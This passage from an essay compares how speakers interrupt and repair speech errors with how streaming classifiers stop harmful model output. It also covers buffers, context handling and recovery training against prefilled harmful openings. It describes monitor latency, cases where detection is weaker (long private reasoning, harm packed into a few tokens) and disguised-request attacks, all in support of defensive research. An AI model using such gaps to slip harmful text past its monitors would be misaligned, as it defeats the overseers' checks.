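The model reproduced the spread of both intervals measured in earlier experiments and explained why both get shorter when people talk faster. This shows that an inner loop using comprehension would be quick enough, though other mechanisms might be too. The patients who correct their own speech without understanding other people's are still evidence against the comprehension loop. The model's account of what happens after detection doesn't depend on how the speaker detected the error, so it could be right even if the loop is wrong.

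Nooteboom and Quené, in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors* (2019), tested several of the model's predictions with tongue twisters. In their first experiment, 27 Dutch students said each of 96 four-word strings, such as "wok rapper roeper wal", as fast as they could, three times from the screen and three times from memory. The strings made it easy to mix up two consonants, here "w" and "r", and the students repaired about 600 such errors.

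Speakers typically stopped 160–195 milliseconds after the error began, close to the model's 200, but the times ranged from almost zero to more than a second. The distribution tapered off toward zero, whereas it would have been cut off abruptly there if speakers had often caught errors early enough to say none of the wrong sound. Nooteboom and Quené therefore concluded that speakers rarely intercept an error completely. Even when speakers detect an error in inner speech, they usually start to say it.

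This is hard to reconcile with the taboo-word experiments, in which people seemed to hold back embarrassing slips. Perhaps speakers in those cases usually select the right words before they start talking, so there is nothing to interrupt. Or people may hold back for longer when a slip would be more embarrassing than a mixed-up consonant in a tongue twister.

The position of the error within the word also affected when speakers stopped. When saying strings of two-syllable words, they stopped about 180 milliseconds into a word if its first consonant was wrong, but 337 milliseconds into it if a middle consonant was wrong. The time from the error itself to the stop was about the same in both cases, so speakers seem to check a word from beginning to end rather than all at once. They were also much less likely to detect errors in the middle of words.

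Speakers began the correction at the moment they stopped more often than a smooth distribution of gaps would predict, which again suggests that the correction was often ready early. *Testing a theory of repairing segmental speech errors* reports two other experiments, which primed people to swap the first consonants of two words. The times from error to cutoff fell into two overlapping groups about 500 milliseconds apart, divided at 432 milliseconds. Nooteboom and Quené attribute the early group to checking inner speech and the late group to checking overt speech. About 13% of the early repairs had no gap between cutoff and correction, compared with 4% of the late ones.

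Preventing speakers from hearing themselves made almost no difference, even to the late group. They may have been detecting these errors by feeling their mouths move. If so, "outer loop" is still a fair name, but the loop doesn't depend on hearing.

### Talking on until the correction is ready

A rival view is that speakers often keep talking after they notice an error and stop only when they have a replacement. Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey (2008), in *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking*, describe this as a choice between accuracy and fluency, since stopping at once limits the inaccurate speech but talking on avoids a silence. They measured the gap between stopping and resuming in 448 repairs, both major ones, such as fresh starts, and minor ones, such as corrected sounds. A fresh start presumably takes more planning, so comparing the two helps show whether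 people plan the repair before or after they stop. They concluded that speakers stopped when they were ready to produce the repair, not when they detected the problem.

Tydgat, Stevens, Hartsuiker and Pickering reached a more moderate conclusion in 2011. In Nooteboom and Quené's summary, speakers can stop very quickly after detecting an error but sometimes carry on, and one reason is that they have no correction yet.

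The timing of repairs is compatible with both views. When there is no gap between the stop and the correction, the speaker could have planned the correction during an unavoidable lag before stopping, or could have delayed the stop until the correction was ready. A speaker who stops late could have noticed the error late, or noticed it early and kept talking. Plug and Carter point out that this ambiguity also affects the evidence for two loops, because researchers who use timing to sort repairs into early and late detections assume that people stop when they notice an error. Two checks explain two separate groups of times more easily than differences in how long people wait, but speakers may have noticed some errors in the late group early.

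One way to avoid this difficulty is to control when the reason to stop appears. In *Halting in single word production* (Slevc and Ferreira, 2006), people named pictures but tried to stop whenever they heard or saw a different word. For a picture of a lamp, the other word might be "candle", which has a related meaning, or "landing", which starts with the same sounds. Similar sounds affected people's ability to stop, but similar meaning didn't. If the monitor compares meanings, as in Levelt's account, similar meanings should have made stopping harder. The word's emotional content also affected stopping in one experiment. But people in this task had no correction to prepare, so the results show how well they can stop, not when they would choose to.

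The main interruption rule probably describes how fast people can stop. Nooteboom and Quené similarly treat Hartsuiker and Kolk's predicted stopping time as a minimum. The exception for correct words shows that speakers don't always stop as fast as they can, since they sometimes finish a word for the listener's sake.

Waiting to stop often makes sense in conversation, because silence is awkward and another syllable or two does little damage. In a harmful answer, the next sentence may do the damage. A refusal also takes much less planning than describing a corrected route through a pattern of dots, so a model or the system running it can stop before working out what to say next.

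### From milliseconds to tokens

Slevc and Ferreira cite Levelt's estimate that people produce about 150 words a minute, or one word every 400 milliseconds. At that rate, a speaker says half a word during a lag of 200 milliseconds. If four tokens make about three words, a model writing 50 tokens a second would write roughly 15 times as fast as a person talks. It would produce 10 tokens, or seven or eight words, in the same 200 milliseconds.

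Milliseconds matter to a speaker because the mouth keeps moving while the brain is still detecting the error. A model differs from a speaker in that engineers can pause it between tokens until every check finishes. The answer then takes longer, but the model writes no extra harmful tokens during the check. Services may prefer to let the model keep writing while a classifier checks the text, in which case they need to know how many tokens it will write before the check finishes.

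Suppose a service checks an answer every c tokens, and the model writes another d tokens before the classifier gives its verdict. If harm is equally likely to begin anywhere between two checks, then

average harmful tokens before the stop = c/2 + d

worst case = c + d

With a check every 100 tokens and a classifier delay of 10 tokens, the service stops the model after 60 harmful tokens on average and 110 at worst. If it keeps the latest 120 tokens in a delivery buffer, the user sees none of the harmful ones. At 50 tokens a second, the buffer delays the first words by 120/50 = 2.4 seconds, and the text then arrives at its normal speed.

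Changing the settings gives very different results:

| Writing speed | Check every | Classifier delay | Average | Worst case | Wait needed to hide the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 100 tokens | 10 tokens | 60 tokens | 110 tokens | 2.2 seconds |
| 50 tokens a second | 25 tokens | 10 tokens | about 23 tokens | 35 tokens | 0.7 seconds |
| 50 tokens a second | 1 token | 10 tokens | about 11 tokens | 11 tokens | 0.2 seconds |
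| 200 tokens a second | 100 tokens | 40 tokens | 90 tokens | 140 tokens | 0.7 seconds |

The last row uses the same 200-millisecond classifier as the first, but a faster model. The model has written more harmful text by the time it stops, but hiding that text delays the user less. Checking more often reduces both the amount of harmful text and the delay, but it uses more computing power and allows more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' rethinking method also checks at intervals, whereas Fu and colleagues' privacy monitor reads every token.

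These calculations assume that the model writes at a steady speed, that harm begins at a definite token and that the service releases no text until a check has cleared it. They also assume, least realistically, that the classifier recognises harm from its first token. If the classifier needs 30 harmful tokens to detect harm, the average rises from 60 to 90 and the worst case from 110 to 140. The 120-token buffer would then let some harmful text through in about one case in five, though never more than 20 tokens.

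### Monitors that read along

Researchers can measure how much text a classifier needs. Companies have usually checked answers with classifiers designed for complete texts, so a service either shows harmful text before withdrawing it or makes everyone wait for the whole answer. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found that the obvious shortcut, running the same classifier on unfinished answers, works badly. A classifier built on Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers when it read them whole, but 37% when it judged them as they were being generated. It had learned to assess finished texts, and an unfinished answer can look quite different.

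Li and colleagues trained their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, on labels for individual words as well as whole answers. To label the words with little effort, they had a language model pick out the harmful sentences and then marked every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. The monitor scores each new token using the request and everything written so far, and it stops the answer once it has flagged k tokens, a threshold the service sets.

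The largest version wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. On average, the monitors needed the first 18% of an answer's tokens. They caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. The harmful answers in the dataset averaged 416 words, so 18% is around 75 words, or 100 tokens. A model writing 50 tokens a second would produce that in about two seconds.

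That figure is measured from the start of the answer, not from the start of the harmful content. Some of those 100 tokens may have been a harmless introduction, and the monitor may sometimes have stopped an answer before it contained anything harmful. The monitor also reads the request, which could have helped it stop early, because nearly all the harmful answers were responses to harmful requests. It can't have relied on the request alone, because more than a third of the harmless answers were also responses to harmful requests.

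A higher k requires more evidence before a stop, so the monitor cuts off fewer harmless answers but lets more harmful ones finish. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support.

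Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, located the start of harm more carefully. They had several language models continue a harmful answer from each point in it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, that point became a candidate. But models can turn an innocent opening into something harmful, so another model judged the text up to that point without guessing what came next. They marked the first token that failed both tests as the start of the harm.

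The resulting monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, flags an answer when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. In a test on 813 answers, human readers marked the first harmful sentence, and the monitor's first flag fell in that sentence nearly 86% of the time. It was about two points less accurate than a version that read complete answers, which is a small loss for being able to interrupt.

The monitor did worse when the text included the model's private reasoning, which is long and loosely organised. It detected the harm within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of the 569 cases. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take 2.56 seconds, so the 2.4-second buffer in the worked example might well be too short for many of the remaining cases. This matters less if users never see the reasoning.

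Zhao and colleagues also combined the monitor with a 40-token buffer and a system that discards flagged text and has the model try again, up to five times. On requests designed to draw out harmful answers, the unsafe share of a small Qwen3 model's answers fell from 52.5% to 14.3%, according to the stricter of two judges. The buffer was only a third of the size of the one in the worked example, but the interruptions for retries added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

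Commercial services, including Anthropic's, also interrupt answers as they stream. Published tests of research monitors are a better guide to speed because some record where in an answer the stop came, though others leave timing out. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a newer streaming monitor and compares it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Streaming Content Monitor and Kelp. The comparison counts an answer as unsafe if a monitor triggers at any point, so a monitor that reacts to the first harmful sentence scores no better than one that reacts to the last.

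### Why early checks have little to go on

A cake recipe for a guest with a nut allergy might begin "Start by grinding 100 grams of", and the next word could be "oats" or "almonds". Nothing harmful has been written yet, so even the best monitor can only estimate how likely the answer is to go wrong. If it stops the model here, it will also stop many recipes that would have continued safely with "oats".

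A check this early therefore predicts how the rest of the answer will go. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues didn't rely on continuations alone to label their data, and they say ambiguous wording early in an answer is still a weakness of their monitor. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the answer opened by explaining that an activity was illegal and harmful, and the monitor responded to the "However" that came before the instructions. That word is a useful hint in context, but most sentences that begin with "However" are harmless.

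A speaker who means to say "oats" can tell that "al-" is wrong, but a monitor that only reads the text can't tell which word was intended. A probe on the model's activations might detect some of that intention if the model has already settled on almonds, though it could still miss that almonds are dangerous for this guest.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of harm

In that recipe, almost all the harm comes from one ingredient. A monitor that stops the answer ten tokens after "almonds" scores very well on all of these measures, but without a buffer, the user has already read the word. If the answer had instead begun with 60 tokens of insults, stopping it halfway would have prevented about half the harm. A leaked door code is an even clearer example of concentrated harm than the recipe, since it may take up only a few tokens and the next hundred can't make the leak much worse.

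Conversely, stopping 300 tokens into a long set of dangerous instructions could prevent nearly all the harm if the instructions are useless without their last step. Levelt's syllable count has the same limitation, because it measures how late a speaker stopped but not how far the listener had been misled.

Percentages are even worse, because they depend on the length of the answer. Stopping at 18% means stopping after 18 words of a 100-word answer but after 360 words of a 2,000-word one. Li and colleagues found that harmful words were spread fairly evenly through harmful answers. This is weak evidence that every stretch of text is equally dangerous, because their labelling method marks nearly every content word in a harmful sentence, whether it is the crucial detail or padding.

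A better test would measure how much harm someone could do with the text that reached the user before the stop, since two monitors that both stop after 60 tokens could prevent very different amounts of harm. Token counts would still be useful for deciding how many tokens a buffer should hold.

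## What happens to the words already produced

Stopping leaves some bad text in front of the reader unless a buffer catches all of it. Speakers always have this problem because they can't unsay a word, so they have to let the listener know which words to disregard and what to put in their place. A chat service can erase text from the screen, but the reader may already have read it, and it may still be in the model's context.

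### Abandoning, restarting, replacing and qualifying

Suppose someone giving directions has just said "Go left at the". They could abandon the sentence ("have you got a pencil?"), restart it ("OK, begin at the bottom of the map"), replace part of it ("sorry, right at the"), or qualify it ("well, slightly left at the").

Schegloff's ten operations, as Mostovaia and Pfeiffer list them, are a finer classification, with separate entries for inserting, deleting and reordering. Researchers disagree about which are most common. In one survey they are replacing and repeating, in another replacing and inserting, and aborting is not among them in either. *Disfluencies in Public and Private Speech* also treats abandoned structures as marginal compared with self-repairs. Speech researchers have therefore studied aborting relatively little, although it is the kind of repair that most resembles dropping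 a harmful answer.

Some repairs change what the speaker is doing as well as the wording. Mostovaia and Pfeiffer mention speakers who begin a suggestion and turn it into an invitation or an offer. A model that begins giving instructions and then declines makes a similar change.

Levelt counted how his speakers resumed after stopping:

| Type of repair | Replaced the faulty word directly | Went back to an earlier word first | Began with new material |
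|---|---|---|---|
| Error (399 repairs) | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| Appropriateness (290 repairs) | 30% | 25% | 44% |

The 44% overstates how often speakers started afresh. In 96 of those 129 cases, the speaker was qualifying the original words, adding a detail and then repeating them, as in "right on the, somewhat right on the paper". Without these and four similar error repairs, only 59 of the 689 repairs, about 9%, were fresh starts.

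People correcting an error therefore change as little as they can, which wouldn't be enough for a harmful answer.

### How the old sentence limits the new one

A speaker who breaks off can't resume just anywhere. "Did you go right, go left?" is an acceptable repair, but "Did you go right, you go left?" sounds wrong. Levelt proposed a rule to explain the difference. Call the words before the interruption α and the repair γ. The repair is well-formed if and only if there is some β that makes this string grammatical:

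α β and γ

Here β completes the phrase that the speaker broke off, and it may be empty. For "To the right is a green, a blue node", β is "node", and the test gives "To the right is a green node and a blue node", which is grammatical, so the repair is fine. The bad example gives "Did you go right and you go left?", which is ungrammatical.

Levelt checked 913 repairs and found only 17 problematic cases, of which only nine counted against the rule. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems. *A Dual System for Producing Self-Repairs in Spontaneous Speech* (van Wijk and Kempen, 1987) reports that the speaker had stopped during or just after the wrong word in up to three-quarters of these repairs. Speakers who stop that early usually go back no further than the start of the phrase, and such a repair can hardly break the rule.

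Van Wijk and Kempen therefore arranged for people to stop late. Participants described a drawing of a man and a clown, and part of the drawing changed while they were talking. The man's moustache might turn into glasses. If the speaker had already reached the verb, the rule required a long step back, as in "the man with the moustache greets the, uh, the man with the glasses". In pilot experiments, people frequently and systematically broke the rule.

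The researchers concluded that speakers have two repair strategies, reformulation and lemma substitution. Levelt's rule applies only to reformulation, in which the speaker rebuilds part of the sentence. In lemma substitution, the speaker swaps one word for another and goes back only within a phonological phrase, a group of words spoken as a unit.

Details that disappeared from the drawing caused a different difficulty. If the clown's bag vanished, many people in the pilots found it hard to leave it out and said "without bag" instead. They had already mentioned the bag, so they had to retract it explicitly.

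Both strategies apply when the speaker still wants to express roughly the same message. Abandoning the message may be easier, at least grammatically. Levelt suggested that his rule might need an exception allowing a speaker to begin a new sentence wherever the old one broke off. If so, "Fold in the ground, sorry, I can't recommend this recipe" is acceptable English, and a model could grammatically begin a refusal after any word, even partway through a harmful sentence.

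### How listeners know what to discard

A listener has to notice that something is wrong, find the error and fit the correction in. *Lingering effects of disfluent material on comprehension of garden path sentences* (Lau and Ferreira, 2005) cites earlier experiments which found that listeners can't use prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, to recognise trouble until the speaker has broken off.

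Editing terms help at that point. Levelt's speakers used one in 62% of error repairs but only 28% of appropriateness repairs, and they chose different words for the two. They used the Dutch word for "no" 20 times, 17 of those times after a wrong word. The Dutch word for "thus", which implies that the earlier statement still holds, was the most common term in appropriateness repairs and never appeared in an error repair.

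"Uh" mostly shows that the speaker has only just run into trouble. When speakers corrected a wrong word, they said "uh" 33% of the time if they had stopped partway through it, but 15% of the time if they had gone on to later words. Levelt thought "uh" was more like a noise people make when they get stuck than a word with a fixed meaning.

The first word of the repair often shows where the correction belongs. In "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue", the second "from" indicates that the correction replaces the words starting at the first "from". Levelt found 345 repairs whose first word had already appeared in the sentence, and in 328 of them the speaker meant the listener to resume from that word. He showed that listeners could use the first word to place the correction, but not that they do.

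Speakers can also mark a correction with their voice. Levelt and Cutler (1983), in *Prosodic marking in speech repair*, analysed more than 400 repairs and found that speakers made the correction sound different more often when the original was wrong than when it was merely less suitable, and more often when there were few possible alternatives. The grammar of the repair made no difference.

There is good evidence that listeners respond to editing terms before they hear the correction. Lowder and Ferreira (2016), in *Prediction in the Processing of Repair Disfluencies*, tracked the eyes of 28 students as they looked at four pictures and heard sentences such as "the chef reached for some salt uh I mean some ketchup". One picture showed pepper, which the speaker never mentioned. Students were more likely to look at the pepper after "uh I mean" than after "and also", so hearing "salt" can't be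 the only reason they looked. A second experiment found a similar pattern for "not some salt but rather some ketchup". Listeners seem to treat "I mean" rather like "not", and start working out what else the speaker could have meant.

A written answer has no voice to mark a correction, so the wording has to make it clear. From "Wait," a reader learns that something is wrong but not what, while "Use 100 grams of ground oats, not ground almonds" identifies the mistake and the replacement. An unannounced change of direction is riskier in writing because readers can mistake it for the next step. Speakers often leave fresh starts unannounced (67% of Levelt's cases had no editing term), but their listeners may be able to hear the break.

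### Corrected words still affect the listener

Even after a clear correction, the original words still affect listeners. Lau and Ferreira showed this with sentences that are easy to misread, such as "The little girl selected for the role celebrated with her parents". Most people first assume that the girl did the selecting, and stumble at "celebrated". The word "chosen" prevents that mistake, because "the little girl chosen for the role" can only mean that somebody chose her.

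In the first experiment, students heard a speaker say either "chosen, uh, selected" or "picked, uh, selected", and judged whether the whole sentence was grammatical. "Picked" is as ambiguous as "selected", but "chosen" is not. Students accepted the sentence slightly more often after "chosen", even though the corrected sentences were identical and a listener who had deleted the first verb would judge both alike. The difference may have been small because students accepted about 90% of the test sentences anyway.

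The second experiment, with 24 students in the analysis, tested the reverse case. In "The little girl chosen, uh, selected the right answer", the girl does the selecting, but "chosen" wrongly suggests that someone chose her. Students judged these sentences grammatical 13% less often than the versions with "picked", although they were told not to count a corrected error as a mistake.

Lau and Ferreira explain this with an overlay model. The listener lays the structure of the new verb over the old one instead of deleting the old one first, and where the two don't match, parts of the old structure remain. Lowder and Ferreira describe another result that fits this model. People found "you should drop, uh, put the ball" more acceptable than "you should put the ball", even though "put" needs a place and neither sentence gives one. "Drop" doesn't need a place, and its structure apparently still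 affected how people judged the corrected sentence.

These experiments used scripted corrections, and speakers rarely swap one verb for another in real speech. Such swaps made up 0.7% of the disfluencies in the telephone conversations that Lau and Ferreira checked. Judging grammar might also make people pay unusual attention to form. Some students may have misremembered the sentence and judged it with the wrong verb in place, but the withdrawn word would still have had an effect.

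In *Misspoken words affect the perception and retrieval of intended words*, Karimi, Diaz and Ferreira (2020) avoided the grammar task by telling 54 students they were taking an opinion survey. The students heard about a passenger on a plane in bad turbulence, then a question such as "What do you think this stewardess uh I mean passenger should do?" When the question mentioned only the passenger, 85.5% of the gendered pronouns in their answers were masculine. The share fell to 57.8% after "stewardess, uh I mean". After "pilot", it was 88%, not a significant change.

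The effect is large, but it comes from only 616 answers, about a fifth of the total, because students mostly avoided "he" and "she". Some students may also have thought the speaker was giving a better description of the same person, in which case "stewardess" was still useful information. When Karimi and colleagues kept only the items that were clearly errors, the fall was smaller, from 85.6% to 62.9%.

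Their second experiment used sentences like "Mary uh I mean Julie walked away from Robert". People continuing the story were less likely to refer to Julie with a pronoun than when the speaker had never mentioned Mary. People tend to save pronouns for whoever comes to mind most easily, so Mary was probably still competing with Julie for their attention.

Hearing less of the wrong word also helps. Lau and Ferreira describe a study in which Brennan and Schober gave people instructions such as "Move to the yel- purple square". People coped better with "yel-" than with the full word "yellow", and made more mistakes the more wrong material they heard. They responded faster when the gap before the correction was longer, either because they had more time to recover or because the gap made the error more obvious. This is a reason for a model to stop early even when a correction will follow.

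The listener's response to the wrong word may matter even more. In *Do speakers and listeners remember the speech errors or the repairs* (Lakhani and Nozari, 2022), people listened to instructions to click on pictures and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had to click quickly often clicked on the wrong picture before hearing the correction, and they later remembered the wrong words better than the corrected ones. A new group heard the same recordings but waited for the speaker's final choice, and they recognised 66% of the corrected words and 47% of the wrong ones.

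Lakhani and Nozari describe the 47% as no better than chance and conclude that the errors left no reliable trace in memory. I don't think that follows. People in this group said "yes" to only about 9% of the words they hadn't heard, so they must have remembered quite a lot of the errors to say "yes" to 47% of them. Waiting clearly helped, but it didn't remove the errors from memory entirely.

The wrong word also always came first, which might partly explain why people who clicked on it remembered it better. Lakhani and Nozari accept this but reply that errors always come before their repairs in real conversation too.

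None of these studies tested whether people go on believing a dangerous claim after someone withdraws it. But they make it hard to argue that a corrected answer is as good as one that was right from the start, especially when the reader follows instructions as they appear on the screen.

### What stays in the model's context

A model's context is all the text it receives as input when it produces the next token. If a model writes "almonds" and then "sorry, oats", both words stay in the context and can influence everything that follows.

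Bad text left in place can cause further bad text, as Kwon found by blocking a base model's attention to a harmful opening. That is a good reason to remove the opening from the context, but doing so also removes the evidence that anything went wrong. If the software deletes both the almond suggestion and its correction, the model may well suggest almonds again for the same reason it did the first time.

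A service can clear text from the screen without clearing it from the model's context, or the reverse. If it clears only the screen, the model continues from words that the reader can no longer see. If it clears only the context, the reader may ask "Why did you say almonds?" and the model will have no record of saying it. Some researchers train models to produce a special token that marks earlier text for removal, but other software still has to remove the text from both the screen and the context.

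Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* explains that the company's service for developers adds no message when a classifier stops an answer midway, so the developer has to write any explanation the user gets. The developer also pays for the tokens produced before the stop.

Anthropic requires the developer to remove or rewrite the refused turn before the conversation continues, and warns that refusals will otherwise continue. The sample code in Anthropic's newer instructions empties the whole conversation. That is safe and simple, but a user who had mentioned a nut allergy ten messages earlier would have to mention it again. These steps clear the context, but the developer's own software controls whether the partial answer also disappears from the screen.

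### One recipe under four policies

A user asks for a cake recipe for a guest with a nut allergy. The model lists the ingredients, including 150 grams of ground almonds, and explains how to mix the eggs and sugar. It then writes "fold in 100 grams of ground almonds", and the error is detected just after that. The other 50 grams would have gone on top. There is no delivery buffer, so the user has seen everything written so far.

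| Policy | What is on the screen | What is in the context | Does the user learn what was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent stop | The recipe up to the almonds | The same | No |
| Explained stop | The same, with a warning | The same, with the warning | Yes |
| Deletion and restart | A new recipe with oats | The new recipe, and the old one unless the software removes it | Only if a note explains it |
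| Local edit | The old recipe, with a correction after the almonds | The same | Yes, if the correction gives the reason |

The silent stop is worst here, even though it produces the fewest words. Anyone who bakes can guess that the mixture now goes into a tin and then the oven, so leaving out the remaining steps offers little protection. The user may also assume that the connection failed and type "go on". The model would then continue from a context that includes the almonds but no warning about them.

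An explained stop can be one sentence: "Stop, this recipe contains almonds, which aren't safe for your guest." The user still needs a recipe but knows what to avoid, and the warning stays in the context for the next attempt. If the model had no safe recipe to offer, this would be a complete recovery.

Deleting the text and restarting leaves the cleanest page. This suits a user who comes back later to read the recipe, because they can't pick up the wrong version by mistake. It is less suitable for someone who has already weighed out the almonds and is looking at the bowl when the text changes. A one-line note saying that the first version contained almonds would solve most of this problem. Mentioning almonds again does no harm, but a note about a leaked door code should say only that the answer contained private information, without repeating the code.

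A local edit keeps the parts that were right. In a recipe, the model might write "sorry, use ground oats, because almonds aren't safe for your guest". But the ingredients list still includes 150 grams of almonds, and a model that fixes only the current step could later sprinkle the last 50 grams over the top. The edit has to cover everything that depends on the mistake, including text already on the screen.

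For this recipe, I would have the model either delete the text and restart with a note, or make a local edit and then give a corrected list of ingredients. If a buffer had held back the whole recipe, the model could restart without a note, since the user would have seen none of it. If the request itself had been harmful, there would be no acceptable substitute like oats, so the model could only stop and explain why, with or without deleting what it had written.

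### When half an action is worse than all or none

Always stopping at once is a sensible rule for most harmful text, provided the model then says why, because unfinished text usually has no effect until somebody uses it. Exceptions include someone rewiring a light switch while reading the instructions, who could be left with loose wires and no next step.

Agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands, so an unfinished command can do harm if software runs it. In SQL, a common database language, "DELETE FROM customers WHERE inactive = true" deletes the records of inactive customers. If the model stops after "customers", the command is still valid, but it deletes every customer's record. Software should therefore never run a command that the model didn't finish.

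Whole commands can leave a task half done too. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records into a new database. It has moved 6,000 of 10,000 when it realises that it should have waited until the shop closed. The website can't use either database in this state. With some invented figures, stopping at once keeps the shop offline for 180 minutes until an engineer arrives, while finishing takes 2 minutes. Undoing the work takes 5 minutes but has a 10% chance of failing, after which the shop must also wait the 180 minutes for the engineer:

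expected time offline if it undoes the work = 5 + 0.1 × 180 = 23 minutes

Finishing is clearly best and stopping is worst. But suppose the agent detects that it is losing part of every address it moves, and that repairing a finished migration would take the shop offline for a day. Finishing would then take 2 + 1,440 minutes, so undoing is best. If the agent can't undo the work and each further record destroys more data, it should stop immediately. An agent that is emailing private files to the wrong people should also stop immediately, because each message adds harm and leaving the rest unsent does none.

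So an agent needs to compare the harm from stopping, undoing and finishing. Speakers make a much simpler version of this choice when they finish a correct word before breaking off. But the agent may misjudge these harms, and it is the same agent that made the original mistake. If a person orders it to stop, it shouldn't use the harm from leaving the job unfinished as a reason to carry on. It should halt, report that 6,000 records have moved and the shop is offline, and let that person decide what to do next.

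Many databases can make the choice easier by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops before the end, the database discards the changes and keeps the old records. If a transaction isn't possible, the agent can work in batches that each leave the shop usable, and check for problems between them. It should raise any objection to the task itself before the first change, when stopping leaves nothing half done.

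## Teaching recovery from written examples

The developer who trained a companion chatbot to take back its bowling invitations reported a marked improvement but gave no figures. The developer also proposed using the method for harmful answers. In this method, a developer shows a model the beginning of a bad answer and trains it to interrupt and correct itself. The bad beginning is only input, so the model isn't trained to write it.

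Researchers have tested several versions of this idea since 2024. Most taught models to recover from openings that someone else had written, and it is less clear how well this training carries over to a model's own mistakes.

### Leaving the bad beginning out of the loss

Ordinary training on example answers makes every token of the answer more probable. Suppose an example reads "Grind 100 grams of almonds. Sorry, almonds aren't safe for your guest, so use oats." Training on the whole text would teach the model to apologise after suggesting almonds, but it would also teach the model to suggest almonds. Loss masking avoids this by multiplying each token's loss by a number m:

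loss = −Σ m × ln p(token | request, answer so far)

Here m is 0 for the bad beginning and 1 from "Sorry" onwards. The model's later predictions still depend on the bad beginning, but training doesn't make the model more likely to write it.

Masking matters most for mistakes the model rarely makes, because training raises a token's score most when the model assigns it a low probability. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) masks its bad openings for the same reason, to avoid teaching a model to write something harmful on purpose and then take it back.

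Masking a mistake during training neither encourages nor discourages it directly, so a model could learn to apologize perfectly and still make the mistake as often as before. To make the mistake rarer, developers also need examples that are good from the first word.

### Qi and colleagues' recovery examples

Qi and colleagues, who had argued that safety training barely reaches past the first few tokens, also tried to deepen it. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

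p(harmful answer) = p(first words) × p(rest | first words)

If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the answer looks very unlikely, with a probability of 0.0009. But if the model gets past the first words, it will finish the answer nine times out of ten. Recovery training targets this second factor.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes a training set of 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request in training. Otherwise, it followed the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100, and the loss covered only the refusal. The switch to the refusal is abrupt because the harmful text can break off mid-sentence, with the refusal starting at the next word.

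To stop the model from forgetting how to be useful, they mixed in harmless requests, paired with the answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat had given before this training:

loss = 0.2 × loss on refusals + 0.8 × loss on ordinary answers

They then supplied the opening of a harmful answer and counted how often the model went on to write something harmful:

| Tokens supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
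|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

That is a large effect for 256 examples. The training only slightly reduced how often judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Every opening in the table is shorter than the longest ones in training, so the test doesn't measure recovery from openings longer than those. Another of their tests comes closer to on-policy errors because the model wrote its own openings. When they varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens, the original model gave harmful answers to 54.9% of requests and the trained one to 11.3%. But half of the recovery training was practice at refusing from the first word, so the drop may reflect fewer bad openings rather than better recovery.

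### Two other methods from 2024

Xu, Cai and colleagues (*Course-Correction*, 2024) began by measuring how well ten open models recovered without special training. They gave each model 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer, sampled 20 short continuations and had GPT-4o judge whether each one corrected course. Llama-3-8B corrected course 96% of the time and Qwen2-7B 85%, but the much larger Qwen2-72B did so only 18% of the time, so size doesn't explain the differences.

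Some of these rates are far higher than the refusal rates of under 10% that Zhang and colleagues found after 25 tokens. The supplied answers differed, which may explain part of the gap. A judge model can also recognize corrections that a search for stock refusals would miss.

To create training data, Xu and colleagues produced six answers to each of 50,000 harmful requests and ranked them. The best answer was safe from the start. The next four began harmfully but included a correction about one, two, three or four fifths of the way through, with earlier corrections ranked higher. The worst was harmful throughout. To produce the corrections, they cut off a harmful answer, added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" and used Llama-2-7B-Chat to generate the rest. Each set of six answers gave 15 pairs to compare, for a total of 750,000.

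They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which compares a preferred answer A with a worse answer B:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the model before this training, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as A becomes more probable relative to B.

When A and B begin with the same bad opening, the opening doesn't need to be masked. It adds the same amount to each answer's log probability, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and only the text after the answers diverge affects the loss. Ten of the 15 pairs share a bad opening. In the other five, A is safe from the start, so those pairs also teach the model not to begin badly.

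After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat's average rate of correction rose from 61.6% to 83.5%. Qwen2-7B had less room to improve and went from 85.5% to 86.9%.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* went back to imitation but gave the model far more practice. One part of the method resembles Qi and colleagues' examples, with a refusal after a harmful opening of random length. The other part trains the model to say "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer:

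loss = −ln p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) − Σ ln p("sorry" | request, harmful tokens so far)

A 200-token harmful answer therefore gives the model 200 lessons in breaking off, and the first part adds only one more.

On Llama-3-70B, ordinary safety training left 63.6% of answers to four kinds of disguised request harmful. Adding only the random openings reduced this to 55.8%, adding only the "sorry" at every position reduced it to 17.6%, and adding both reduced it to 11.8%.

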